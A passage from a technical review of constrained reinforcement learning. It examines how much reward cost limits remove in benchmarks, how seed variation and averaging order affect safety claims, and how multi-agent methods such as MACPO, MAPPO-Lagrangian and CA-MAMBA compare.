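| Lift, 2 restricted feet | 16.8 / 59.5 | 15.5 / 9.6 | 16.6 / 12.1 | 0.4 / 1.6 |
| Lift, 3 restricted feet | 17.0 / 59.1 | 4.9 / 8.8 | 13.6 / 14.5 | 0.1 / 1.0 |
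| Lift, 4 restricted feet | 15.6 / 135.9 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 1.3 |

On Reach with ten hazards, PPO-Lagrangian kept 9 per cent of PPO's return and FOCOPS kept 61 per cent, both within the limit. More than half of PPO-Lagrangian's lost return was therefore avoidable. On Lift, PPO-Lagrangian kept more than FOCOPS, which barely learned to walk at any level.

Lift comes closest to adding restrictions one at a time, although they all count towards a single cost. P3O lost about 1 per cent of PPO's return with two restricted feet, 20 per cent with three and nearly all of it with four. With four restricted, only the two middle feet may touch the floor freely, and it is unclear whether any policy could walk that way within the limit.

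Results on other tasks show that PPO's return is an unreliable baseline for measuring the loss. On the second level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a return of 73.3 within the cost limit, while PPO earned 30.0 at a cost of 97.3. On the first level of Point Push, changing a general PPO setting that controls how far each update can move the policy raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25.3 to 81.2, with the cost still just under 25. Unconstrained PPO with the original setting earned 64.5. The Safety Gym scores divide by PPO's return, so they understate the loss if that return is well below the best possible.

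A constrained method can also lose reward when the limit does not bind. On the first level of Humanoid Height, in which a two-legged robot must walk in a crouch, PPO, trained without the limit, earned a reward of 5,230 at a cost of 20.2. PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793 at a cost of 6.4. PPO's policy already met the limit, so the limit cannot explain why PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 47 per cent lower.

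PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost below the limit of 25 in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but earned the highest reward among safe methods in only 2. P3O met the limit in 17 and ranked first in 8. The strict cutoff affects these rankings. On the first level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and counted as unsafe, so PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. A cost difference of 0.2 is too small to justify calling one method safe and the other unsafe.

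### Changing the limits and keeping the task

An experiment can directly measure how much reward cost limits take away by keeping the task fixed and changing only the limits. Few experiments do this, and most of those use a single limit.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. This matches the three-route example, where reward falls faster as the limit tightens.

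Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a policy that takes the limit as an input, so they could test the same network at several limits. Their method, UCP, penalises any excess over the limit in each episode, where the usual formulation looks only at the average. On the first level of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task with the Car robot, UCP had these results:

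| Limit | Return | Average cost | Extra return per unit of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | |
| 5 | 30.1 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 32.2 | 6.4 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 0.11 |

Tightening the cost limit from 25 to 0 took away about a fifth of the return. This result depends heavily on how many separate multipliers UCP stores for different limits, which was 31 in this case. With only 4, the return at a limit of zero was 1.5, and a zero limit would have appeared to take away almost all of the return.

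The return depends on the kind of limit as well as its size. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained two versions for a limit of 25 alone. The version with a limit on the average cost earned a return of 36.8 and exceeded 25 in about 33 per cent of episodes. The version that penalised each episode's excess earned 30.1, or 18 per cent less, and exceeded 25 in less than 1 per cent of episodes.

The same paper contains the closest thing to a direct test with several limits. On the second level of Car Goal, Moghimi and Ávila Pires set separate limits on entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases, each with its own multiplier. They averaged the results over five seeds.

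| Limits (hazards, contact, movement) | Return | Hazard cost | Contact cost | Movement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.17 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.99 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 |

Relaxing the hazard limit alone raised reward by 2.7, and relaxing the movement limit alone raised it by 6.9. Relaxing both raised it by 13.6, well above the 9.6 total of the separate gains, probably because a robot needs both limits to be loose to take a direct path to the goal. The reward lost to the hazard limit therefore depends on the movement limit. Tightening the hazard limit from 25 to 0 reduced reward by 2.7 when movement was tightly limited and by 6.7 when it was not.

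Some of these differences may come from imperfect training. Relaxing the contact limit alone raised the reward by 2.5, but the robot touched vases about as rarely as before and spent less time in hazards, so the extra reward can't have come from using the looser limit. The policies also exceeded every limit of zero, so the only setting in the table that kept all three average costs within their limits was the one with three limits of 15.

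That setting also shows that separate limits don't necessarily reduce reward more than a single limit on the combined cost. The version with three limits earned a reward of 14.15 at a combined cost of 12.45, while UCP with a single combined limit earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. The three-limit version used a separate network to predict each cost, which may have helped it.

This experiment changes how tight three limits are but never removes one. Yao and colleagues built Circle tasks with two limits and with three. With GradS, the average reward was higher with the added low-speed limit for Ball and Drone, and slightly lower for Car. If nothing else changed, an extra limit cannot raise the best attainable reward, so the increases must come from training. The low-speed limit pushes the robot to keep moving, which the task also rewards. The comparison therefore does not show how much reward the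 third limit takes away. A reliable estimate would need well-tuned training with and without that limit on the same task.

### Low cost without useful behaviour

An idle agent can count as a success in published scores. With four restricted feet in Spider Lift, PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward, but its cost was low enough to meet the limit, so the result raises the method's percentage of safe results. A team of agents that has not yet learned to move can look safe for the same reason.

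Videos of trained policies confirm this in some cases. Wagner and colleagues describe CPO's robots in Car Circle as moving back and forth near the centre, earning little reward and rarely reaching the boundary. In Car Goal the robots avoid the area that contains both the goals and the hazards, and in Swimmer Velocity they sometimes stay in place or swim backwards.

Even an agent that moves may never get close to its limit. In a speed-limited walking task in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, none of the baseline methods taught the humanoid robot to walk fast enough to reach the speed threshold. Their near-zero costs don't show whether they could keep a faster robot within the limit.

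Excessive caution may not even prevent accidents. In the same paper, simulated cars had to overtake on a two-lane road, and the cost included collisions, driving off the road and serious traffic violations. Over 2,000 test drives, one method ran out of time in 887 and collided in 97, while the paper's own method, COX-Q, never ran out of time and collided in 99. Each method was trained only once.

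## Variation between training runs

A count such as 97 or 99 collisions in 2,000 test drives has a standard deviation of about 10 from chance alone, and training with a new seed would have produced a different policy. Most benchmark papers report an average over several training runs, often with a plus-or-minus figure. To judge from these numbers whether the policies meet all the cost limits at once, a reader has to know what kind of variation the figure covers and in what order the experimenters averaged the results.

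### Episodes, checkpoints and seeds

A single policy has different costs in different episodes, because the room layout changes and the policy samples its actions at random. A training run also produces many policies, and experimenters save some as checkpoints. Runs with different seeds end with different policies.

Variation between episodes makes the average cost hard to measure. Suppose a policy has a true average cost of 24 under a limit of 25, and its episode costs have a standard deviation of 30. Over 20 episodes, the measured average has a standard error of 6.7, so this policy would appear to break its limit about 44 per cent of the time. Reducing that rate to 5 per cent would take about 2,400 episodes.

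Testing for longer does not remove the variation between seeds. With n seeds and m test episodes per seed, the variance of the overall average is

(σ²_seed + σ²_episode / m) / n

If the standard deviation is 8 between training seeds and 30 between episodes of the same policy, five seeds with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 4.7. Testing each of the five policies for 2,000 episodes lowers it only to 3.6, while training 20 seeds and testing each for 20 episodes lowers it to 2.3.

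*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates evaluation noise from real differences between seeds for agents in a small grid world without cost limits. Evaluation noise explained 16 per cent of the variance between seeds for a network with memory and 37 per cent for one without. Most of the variance was therefore real, but two tests of the same weights correlated at only 0.81 and 0.70, respectively. No comparable breakdown exists for the main results with several cost limits.

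The choice of checkpoints affects the reported results because costs can oscillate during training. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of cost over the whole of training can't distinguish a run with large swings from a steady one. With several limits, averaging over checkpoints can also hide violations. If the ratios of cost to limit for high and low speed alternate between (1.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.3), both average 0.95, yet the policy breaks a limit at every checkpoint. Reporting only the final checkpoint avoids this problem, but when a cost swings around its limit, the result depends on when training stopped.

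Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable only if the software is deterministic. In *GzDRL* (2026), which trains agents in the Gazebo robot simulator, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical checkpoints. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7 per cent of the average.

Constrained training can be less predictable. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that two independent sets of runs on a FormulaOne task had different outcomes. On the driving simulator MetaDrive, repeating a run changed the result about as much as changing the seed did. The paper therefore advises anyone reproducing its results to compare averages over seeds, with their intervals, rather than expect individual runs to match. Its experiments also used more seeds for harder driving, with three on easy roads, five on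 medium ones and ten on hard ones.

### What the printed spreads cover

Ray and colleagues and Ni and colleagues give averages in their tables without any measure of spread. Yao and colleagues include a plus-or-minus figure but don't say in their table captions what it measures. They say the error bars in a separate chart on larger numbers of constraints show the standard deviation, but they don't say whether they first averaged the episodes within each seed.

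Wagner and colleagues describe their reported spreads as standard deviations across five seeds, but some are too large for that. On Car Circle, CPO had an average cost of 0.98 with a spread of 6.63. Costs can't be negative, so the standard deviation of five run averages with a mean of 0.98 is at most about 2.2, which occurs when four are 0 and one is 4.9. The reported spread must therefore include some variation between episodes or checkpoints. Wagner and colleagues average over the last 50 training episodes, which come from two or three successive policies if episodes last 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym.

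A spread can also show that an average describes none of the policies. On a speed-limited task with the one-legged Hopper robot, the share of episodes without an unsafe step was 0.6 ± 0.5 for TRPO-Lagrangian. This is about the largest spread possible for values between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly all of the values must be close to 0 or 1. The simplest explanation is that three of the five runs produced policies that were almost always safe and the other two produced policies that almost never were, although policies may also have switched between the two from one checkpoint to the next.

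In the gradient shaping experiments, GradS with PPO had a normalised worst cost of 0.84 ± 0.46 on Point-Goal with two limits, and Yao and colleagues count this result as safe. But if 0.46 is the standard deviation over five runs, at least one run must have broken a limit. If all five had met their limits, their worst costs would lie between 0 and 1. With an average of 0.84, the largest possible standard deviation would then be 0.36, from four runs at 1 and one at 0.2.

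On this reading, the same is true of at least three of the six results that GradS kept at or below 1 on the three-limit tasks for Ball and Car, including one of 0.65 ± 0.89. If the ± figures are standard errors of the average, the runs varied even more and the conclusion is stronger. If they were calculated from all the episodes pooled together, they don't show how many runs were safe.

A single failed run can also make a method look worse than it usually is. On Car-Circle with two limits, SAC with added gradients had a worst cost of 5.57 ± 12.24. If 12.24 is the standard deviation over five runs, one run would have to be near 27 and the other four near 0.1. That one run would account for most of the poor average of 2.05 for adding gradients across the four algorithms on this task. The other three algorithms averaged 0.88.

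### The order of averaging

An experimenter can take the worst ratio within each episode, within each run, or after averaging each cost over the runs. In the table, each of two runs has two equally common kinds of episode. The runs' average ratios are (0.5, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.5), as in the first example of joint satisfaction.

| | Cost 1 / limit | Cost 2 / limit | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, half of episodes | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
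| Run 1, other half | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Run 1, average | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Run 2, half of episodes | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Run 2, other half | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Run 2, average | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The normalised worst cost is 0.95 if the maximum over costs is taken after all averaging, 1.4 if it is taken within each run, and 1.9 if it is taken within each episode. Taking the maximum earlier can never lower the result. Only the per-run version corresponds to the CMDP, which limits each policy's average costs. The per-episode version is too strict, since a policy that alternates between episodes with cost-to-limit ratios of (2, 0) and (0, 2) meets both limits exactly but scores 2.

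Neither of the main papers with several limits makes clear whether it averaged the costs before or after taking the maximum. Yao and colleagues say that each value averages 20 episodes and five seeds, but not when they took the maximum. Ni and colleagues report the maximum normalised cost "averaged over 5 seeds and 20 episodes", which suggests that they took the maximum first, but doesn't show whether they did so for each episode or for each run.

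If Ni and colleagues averaged before taking the maximum, every run could have broken a limit even though CORMA succeeded on all ten tasks. If they took the maximum within each episode, the scores make its policies look less safe than they are.

Even the middle version lets a safe run offset an unsafe one. Ray and colleagues avoid this in their single-limit experiments by giving every run below the limit a violation score of zero, so their near-zero violations for the Lagrangian methods can't come from safe runs cancelling unsafe ones. For several limits, the most direct measure is the number of runs whose worst cost is at most 1. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues give this number in their main tables.

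### How little a few runs prove

Even a perfect count from a few runs is weak evidence. Let p be the chance that a new seed produces a policy that breaks a limit. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row are all safe is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table gives this bound and the corresponding one for when a single run fails.

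| Seeds | Upper bound if no run fails | Upper bound if one run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Five safe runs out of five therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 45 per cent, though they don't show that such a rate is likely. These bounds also assume that the experimenter measured each policy's cost without error. Ray and colleagues used three seeds, while Yao, Ni and Wagner, each with their own colleagues, used five.

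Runs from different tasks can be pooled to estimate an average failure rate. If ten tasks had five runs each and all 50 runs were safe, the upper bound on the average failure rate across those tasks would be about 6 per cent. The rate on any one task could still be much higher. Published tables rarely allow this calculation because they give average costs rather than the number of safe runs.

Tomilin and colleagues studied how many seeds their benchmark needs by comparing 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average final score with 3 and 20 seeds. They found that seeds beyond the fifth narrow the interval little on most tasks, though the number needed depends on the algorithm. This finding is useful for comparing average scores but less so for estimating how often training fails. If every run is safe, going from 5 to 20 runs lowers the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate from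 45 to 14 per cent.

With only a few seeds, the reported variance can be too small because the sample may not include any bad runs. If one run in five fails badly, there is a 51 per cent chance that three seeds will include no such failure, and a 33 per cent chance that five seeds will include none.

### Meeting several limits in the same run

If each of three limits holds in 90 per cent of runs and the failures are independent, all three hold together in 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of runs. But failures under one policy are unlikely to be independent, because all the costs depend on the same behaviour. The table shows how much dependence affects the joint figure at the same 90 per cent rate.

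| Limits | Failures never coincide | Failures independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 6 | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

When constraints are redundant, the same runs tend to break both limits, so the results should be closer to the last column. Results for conflicting constraints should be closer to the first column, because a run that breaks the high-speed limit is less likely to break the low-speed one.

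If each of three limits is met in 90 per cent of training runs, assuming independence gives an estimate that 73 per cent of runs meet all three. This is fairly cautious, since the lowest possible figure is 70 per cent. With ten limits, assuming independence is no longer cautious, because the share of runs that meet all of them could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent. Success rates for each limit are not enough to narrow this range, so experimenters would have to publish all the costs from each run.

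CORMA succeeded in 11 of 15 settings with three limits, which is also 73 per cent. Each setting's result is an average over five seeds, so this figure is the share of settings with an acceptable average. The share of safe policies may be higher or lower.

### Intervals and robust averages

Small samples have been a problem in reinforcement learning for years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues, who trained five algorithms on six MuJoCo tasks and changed only the seed. The learning curves from different seeds did not overlap, which made comparisons between algorithms unreliable. The survey also reports that Agarwal and colleagues tested a set of Atari games and found that comparing averages from five runs per game makes a change with no real effect look like an improvement more than half the time.

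Agarwal and colleagues recommend interval estimates in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). Their method, the stratified bootstrap, draws runs at random from each task's results, with replacement, until it has as many as the original experiment. It then recalculates the overall score, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the scores as the interval. Intervals for a single task need many more runs than those for a score over many tasks.

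The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so one exceptional run can't decide a comparison. This works well for reward, but for costs it can discard the failures that matter most. Suppose eight runs have worst costs, relative to their limits, of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 2.0 and 3.0. The ordinary mean is 1.16, while the interquartile mean is 0.8, even though a quarter of the policies reach at least twice a limit.

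The bootstrap has a similar weakness when no run fails. Every resample of five safe runs contains only safe runs, so the interval for the failure rate is zero to zero, whereas the exact upper bound is 45 per cent. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), but note that it generally needs more data to give a tight interval. They advise checking the distribution of results to see whether a more powerful method, such as a Student's t interval, is justified.

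On Point-Goal, GradS gave 0.84 ± 0.46 and adding the gradients gave 1.03 ± 0.29. If the ± values are standard deviations over five runs, the t-based 95 per cent interval for the GradS average is 0.27 to 1.41, so the data don't establish that even the average is below 1. The difference between the two methods is 0.19, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.24. GradS passes under the usual rule and adding the gradients fails, but these runs provide little evidence that either is safer. The difference in reward is much clearer, with 16.74 ± 2.05 for GradS and 1.54 ± 1.16 for adding the gradients.

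### Bad episodes that the limit allows

A CMDP limits only the expected cost, so a wide spread in cost between episodes of a single policy is not a sign of failure. If the designer considers the worst episodes unacceptable, the problem is the choice of constraint, and a stricter kind of limit would be more suitable.

Wagner and colleagues make that objection for catastrophic events, and they also tested the effect of allowing more unsafe behaviour. Raising the limit from 0 to 15 made existing algorithms less safe on the speed-limited tasks and Car Circle, with little improvement in reward. On harder tasks, safety also fell, but rewards rose modestly.

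The reply is much weaker for variation between seeds. In the formal problem, the expectation is over the episodes of one policy, and that policy must meet the limit. A policy with an average cost of 45 breaks a limit of 25 even if another seed produced one with an average of 5. Anyone who deploys a single policy therefore needs to know that policy's average cost. The average over seeds would matter to a company that gave each of its robots a policy from a different run and cared only about the fleet's total cost.

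An operator can also train several policies, test them all and keep one that passes. An algorithm that succeeds in only three runs out of five can then still be useful, because the failed runs mainly waste computing time. But the test needs enough episodes to detect policies that exceed the limit. Suppose five policies all have a true average cost of 27 under a limit of 25, and their episode costs have a standard deviation of 20. With 20 test episodes each, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one will appear to pass. With 1,000 episodes each, the chance is below 1 per cent.

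## Teams of agents with cost limits

In a team of agents, each agent can have its own cost limit. Two warehouse robots might each have a limit of 10 collisions per episode, and the team would meet its limits only if both robots stayed within theirs. Team benchmarks could therefore test separate limits directly. The formal model and the main algorithms allow a separate cost and limit for each agent, but most published experiments give the whole team a single cost.

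### The constrained Markov game

Gu and colleagues model the problem as a constrained Markov game, which extends the constrained Markov decision process to n agents. At each step, every agent i chooses an action a^i using its own policy. The agents receive one shared reward, which depends on the state and on all their actions together. Agent i also incurs its own costs, and its cost j has the limit c_j^i. If π stands for the agents' policies taken together, the problem is:

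maximise J(π) subject to J_j^i(π) ≤ c_j^i for every agent i and each of its costs j

A team of four agents with two costs each has eight limits, and π is feasible only if all eight hold.

In this version, an agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so teammates affect it only through the states they bring about. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light, which may not endanger other cars at that moment but can soon do so by disrupting traffic. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead makes each agent's cost depend on every agent's actions, so two cars that enter a junction together can incur a cost immediately.

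A game is cooperative when its agents share a reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that agents in cooperative games typically share their safety constraints too. When each agent has its own reward, the limits may be individual or may apply to everyone, as traffic rules do. The goal may then be an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, rather than a single best policy for the team. The benchmark results on teams come from cooperative games.

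### MACPO: updating agents in turn

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, or MACPO, is a team version of CPO. If all the agents changed their policies at once, each would base its change on teammates that no longer behave as they did in the recorded episodes. MACPO avoids this by updating them one after another:

1. The agents act together for a batch of episodes.
2. The algorithm estimates how much more reward than average each joint action leads to, which is its advantage. It also estimates a cost advantage for each agent's own costs.
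3. It puts the agents in random order.
4. The first agent looks for the change to its network that raises the predicted reward most. The change must keep the agent's own predicted costs within their limits and its new policy within a trust region.
5. The agent tries smaller and smaller versions of this step until one improves the reward and meets the constraints on the recorded data. If the step is infeasible, the agent takes one that only lowers its cost.
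6. The next agent does the same, after the algorithm has reweighted the reward advantages to reflect the earlier changes.

The reweighting multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the actions taken by agents that have already updated. If the first agent raised the probability of an action from 0.2 to 0.3, the next agent gives 1.5 times as much weight to the steps where the first agent took that action. This works because the team's advantage equals the sum of what each agent's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it.

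Gu and colleagues prove that an exact version of the algorithm never lowers the reward and never breaks any agent's limit, provided that the first policies meet all the limits. The proof has to account for agents raising each other's costs. It shows that an update raises cost j of agent i by at most the predicted effect of agent i's own change plus

ν Σ_h D(π^h, π̄^h), where ν = 4γ max|A_j^i| / (1 − γ)²

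D is the largest KL divergence in any state between agent h's old and new policies, and A_j^i is the cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 0.1, ν is 3,960. If one agent is 1 unit below its limit, the values of D for the whole team can then add up to only about 0.00025. In the MuJoCo experiments, Gu and colleagues allowed each agent an average divergence of 0.0065, which makes ν times D at least 26 per agent. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the practical algorithm. The algorithm's recovery step also handles only one cost per agent.

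### MAPPO-Lagrangian: a multiplier for each agent's costs

MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps the turns and the reweighting but replaces the trust-region problem with multipliers. MAPPO is the multi-agent form of PPO. In its turn, agent i replaces the reward advantage A with

A − Σ_j λ_j^i A_j^i

and takes several gradient steps on its policy. Clipping removes any incentive to move the probability of an action beyond 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. After each gradient step, the agent re-estimates its costs and adjusts its multipliers.

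In the published pseudocode, the multipliers start at zero in every turn, and Gu and colleagues used only five gradient steps per turn. They acknowledge that five steps can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training. But the method avoids MACPO's second-order calculations and is simpler to implement.

### Results from 2021 and 2023

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on safe multi-agent MuJoCo, in which each agent moves some of the joints of one robot. They also built Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, a suite of tasks for robot arms. In its Lift and Stack tasks, the cost is 1 when the gripper comes within 2 centimetres of the table. In another task, two arms insert a peg into a hole. Either two agents control seven joints each, or fourteen agents control one joint each.

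The limits on most tasks were strict: 0.2 per episode for Ant, 1 for a longer-bodied version called ManyAgent Ant, and 5 for HalfCheetah. The peg task had a limit of 30. With five seeds per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started from unsafe policies and soon brought costs to zero or nearly zero. The methods without cost limits, including MAPPO, largely exceeded the limits. In the reward curves Gu and colleagues published, MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the harder Ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO. Neither MAPPO-Lagrangian nor MACPO beat HAPPO, a related method without limits, on any task.

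Ji and colleagues later ran both algorithms on eight tasks with a speed rule and a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost.

| Task | Agents | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | 4,260 / 894 | 2,423 / 0.0 | 2,169 / 3.4 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,309 / 950 | 2,171 / 0.0 | 2,172 / 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 5,058 / 976 | 1,751 / 0.3 | 2,470 / 32.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 5,062 / 981 | 1,439 / 0.6 | 1,831 / 9.3 |
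| Hopper | 3 | 2,115 / 565 | 1,002 / 0.0 | 461 / 25.8 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 975 / 159 | 527 / 21.0 | 512 / 32.5 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 39.9 / 102 | 27.9 / 59.7 | −4.0 / 20.8 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 2,691 / 575 | 1,619 / 0.3 | 714 / 30.2 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on seven tasks and MACPO on four, though MACPO exceeded it only slightly on Hopper. On six tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian used almost none of the allowed cost and got 40 to 72 per cent less reward than MAPPO. Some of that loss was probably avoidable, since a faster robot could still have met the limit. The multiplier's step size may have caused this, as it was 0.78, compared with 0.035 for the single-robot version, although the two versions use different optimisers.

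### CA-MAMBA: learning in a simulated model

Both algorithms need fresh experience from the environment for every update. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg compare them with a method that does most of its learning in a simulator it has learned. The method, Cost-Aware MAMBA (CA-MAMBA), adds cost predictions to MAMBA, an earlier multi-agent method.

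The agents first act in the real environment, and the program stores the episodes and uses them to train a world model. The model keeps a compact summary of what each agent has seen and predicts the agent's next summary, the shared reward and the agent's cost. The agents' summaries influence one another through messages. The model then generates 14-step sequences of rewards and costs starting from stored situations, and the agents use PPO to improve their policies on these sequences.

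CA-MAMBA averages the predicted costs of all the agents into a team cost and has one multiplier, β, for the whole team. The policy learns from imagined costs, but the standard multiplier update uses the measured cost of each real episode. This matters because the world model underestimated cost in 17 of the 18 runs that Shmueli and Shperberg checked, typically by about a third. If the real cost were 30 and the model predicted 20, a multiplier based on predictions would fall even though the team was exceeding a limit of 25. On HalfCheetah with that limit, a version whose multiplier used predicted costs ended with an average cost of 87, and only one of its three runs met the limit.

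Shmueli and Shperberg also derive an exact formula for the gap between real and imagined cost over the 14 steps:

gap = Σ_t γ^t (B_c(t) + γ B_V(t))

B_c is the average amount by which the model underestimates the cost of the current step. B_V is the amount by which it underestimates later costs because it mispredicts the next state. For costs of 0 or 1, the gap is at most 13.1ε_c + 83.2ε_P, where ε_c and ε_P bound the model's errors in predicting costs and next states. ε_P is at most the sum of the agents' individual errors plus a term for correlations between agents that the model can't represent. The bound gives no usable safety margin, because it exceeds the largest gap that any model could produce if ε_P is above 0.16, and the training records are not enough to show that the error is that small.

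### Results with a limit of 25

The table compares the methods on three tasks with the speed rule and a cost limit of 25. Each cell shows the reward and then the cost, with the standard deviation over three runs (two for MACPO on HalfCheetah). In HalfCheetah, two agents control three joints each.

| Method | Steps | Ant 2x4 | Ant 4x2 | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA | 1 million | 1,836 ± 678 / 17.4 ± 15.1 | 1,574 ± 304 / 0.5 ± 0.8 | 2,527 ± 229 / 16.6 ± 2.0 |
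| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 439 ± 46 / 0.1 ± 0.2 | 562 ± 52 / 0.3 ± 0.3 | 791 ± 66 / 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| MACPO | 1 million | 268 ± 70 / 0.2 ± 0.1 | 374 ± 96 / 0.3 ± 0.2 | 207 ± 26 / 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 1,580 ± 185 / 1.4 ± 0.3 | 1,866 ± 42 / 0.1 ± 0.2 | 1,141 ± 36 / 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MACPO | 10 million | 798 ± 109 / 10.5 ± 1.7 | 1,287 ± 148 / 23.6 ± 6.0 | 1,374 ± 86 / 22.0 ± 4.2 |

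After 1 million steps, CA-MAMBA earned between 2.8 and 12 times as much reward as the other two methods. Those two methods' near-zero costs at that stage are weak evidence of safety, because the robots had barely learned to move. With ten times as many steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded CA-MAMBA's reward only on Ant 4x2.

All the average costs in the table are within the limit, but at least one CA-MAMBA run on Ant 2x4 exceeded it. The three runs averaged 17.4 with a reported standard deviation of 15.1, which could be at most 13.2 if all three were within the limit. By the same reasoning, MACPO exceeded the limit in at least one of its long runs on Ant 4x2, while all three CA-MAMBA runs on HalfCheetah met it. These run costs are rough, since each CA-MAMBA figure covers only the last 5,000 steps, or about five full-length episodes.

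The result on Ant 2x4 also depends on when training stopped. CA-MAMBA's average cost was zero after 100,000 steps, when the robot was still slow. It rose to 53 after 700,000 steps and 83 after 800,000, then fell to 33 after 900,000 and 17.4 at the end. The multiplier stayed at zero until the robot was fast enough to break the speed rule, and then took hundreds of thousands of steps to grow large enough to bring the cost down.

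CA-MAMBA learned quickly but not safely. Over its 1 million steps, it accumulated about 14,500 units of cost above the limit, whereas MACPO accumulated almost none over the same number of steps. However, CA-MAMBA ended with a much better policy than MACPO reached after 10 million steps, and its total cost of about 23,000 was a quarter of what MACPO incurred over those steps.

### Tight limits and zero casualties

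Shmueli and Shperberg repeated the comparison with much lower limits, which were close to those Gu and colleagues used on two of the three tasks. Each cell again gives the reward, then the cost.

| Method | Steps | Ant 2x4, limit 0.2 | Ant 4x2, limit 1 | HalfCheetah, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA | 1 million | 2,268 / 24.3 | 1,241 / 2.5 | 1,973 / 18.2 |
| CA-MAMBA, tenfold multiplier step | 1 million | 1,618 / 4.1 | 1,559 / 4.2 | 1,481 / 4.6 |
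| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 1,549 / 0.13 | 1,723 / 0.43 | 1,138 / 0.10 |
| MACPO | 10 million | 859 / 1.21 | 1,098 / 3.36 | 1,317 / 5.00 |

CA-MAMBA exceeded all three cost limits with its usual settings. On Ant 2x4, its cost was higher under a limit of 0.2 than under a limit of 25, so tightening the limit did not lower the cost within 1 million steps. A faster multiplier fixed this only on HalfCheetah. MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within all three limits but needed ten times as many steps.

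On HalfCheetah, the slow multiplier seems to be a bigger reason for exceeding the cost limit than the cost predictions. When Shmueli and Shperberg fixed β at 1, which gives cost and reward equal weight in the policy update, all six runs met the limit of 5 and earned about the same reward as before.

The tests also included 12 battles from the strategy game StarCraft, in which each agent controls one unit. The cost is the number of units the team loses. If enemies remain at the end, the team's surviving units normally count as lost too, so a team can't meet the limit by hiding. Each battle had two limits, one of them zero.

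After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both other methods in 23 of the 24 combinations of battle and limit. It met 5 of the 12 looser limits but none of the 12 zero-casualty limits. With 50 times as many steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8 of the looser limits. It was also the only method to meet a zero-casualty limit, which it did in a battle of two units against one.

In a battle between two groups of eight soldiers, the results depended heavily on the multiplier β. With β fixed at zero, the average cost was 5.28 and the team won 63 per cent of the time. Learning β lowered the cost to 2.05 and raised the win rate to 95 per cent. With β fixed at 5, the agents avoided combat and won no battles, and the cost was 8, the highest possible. A cost of 8 can therefore mean either that all eight soldiers died or that all eight survived without winning.

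### The same cost for every agent

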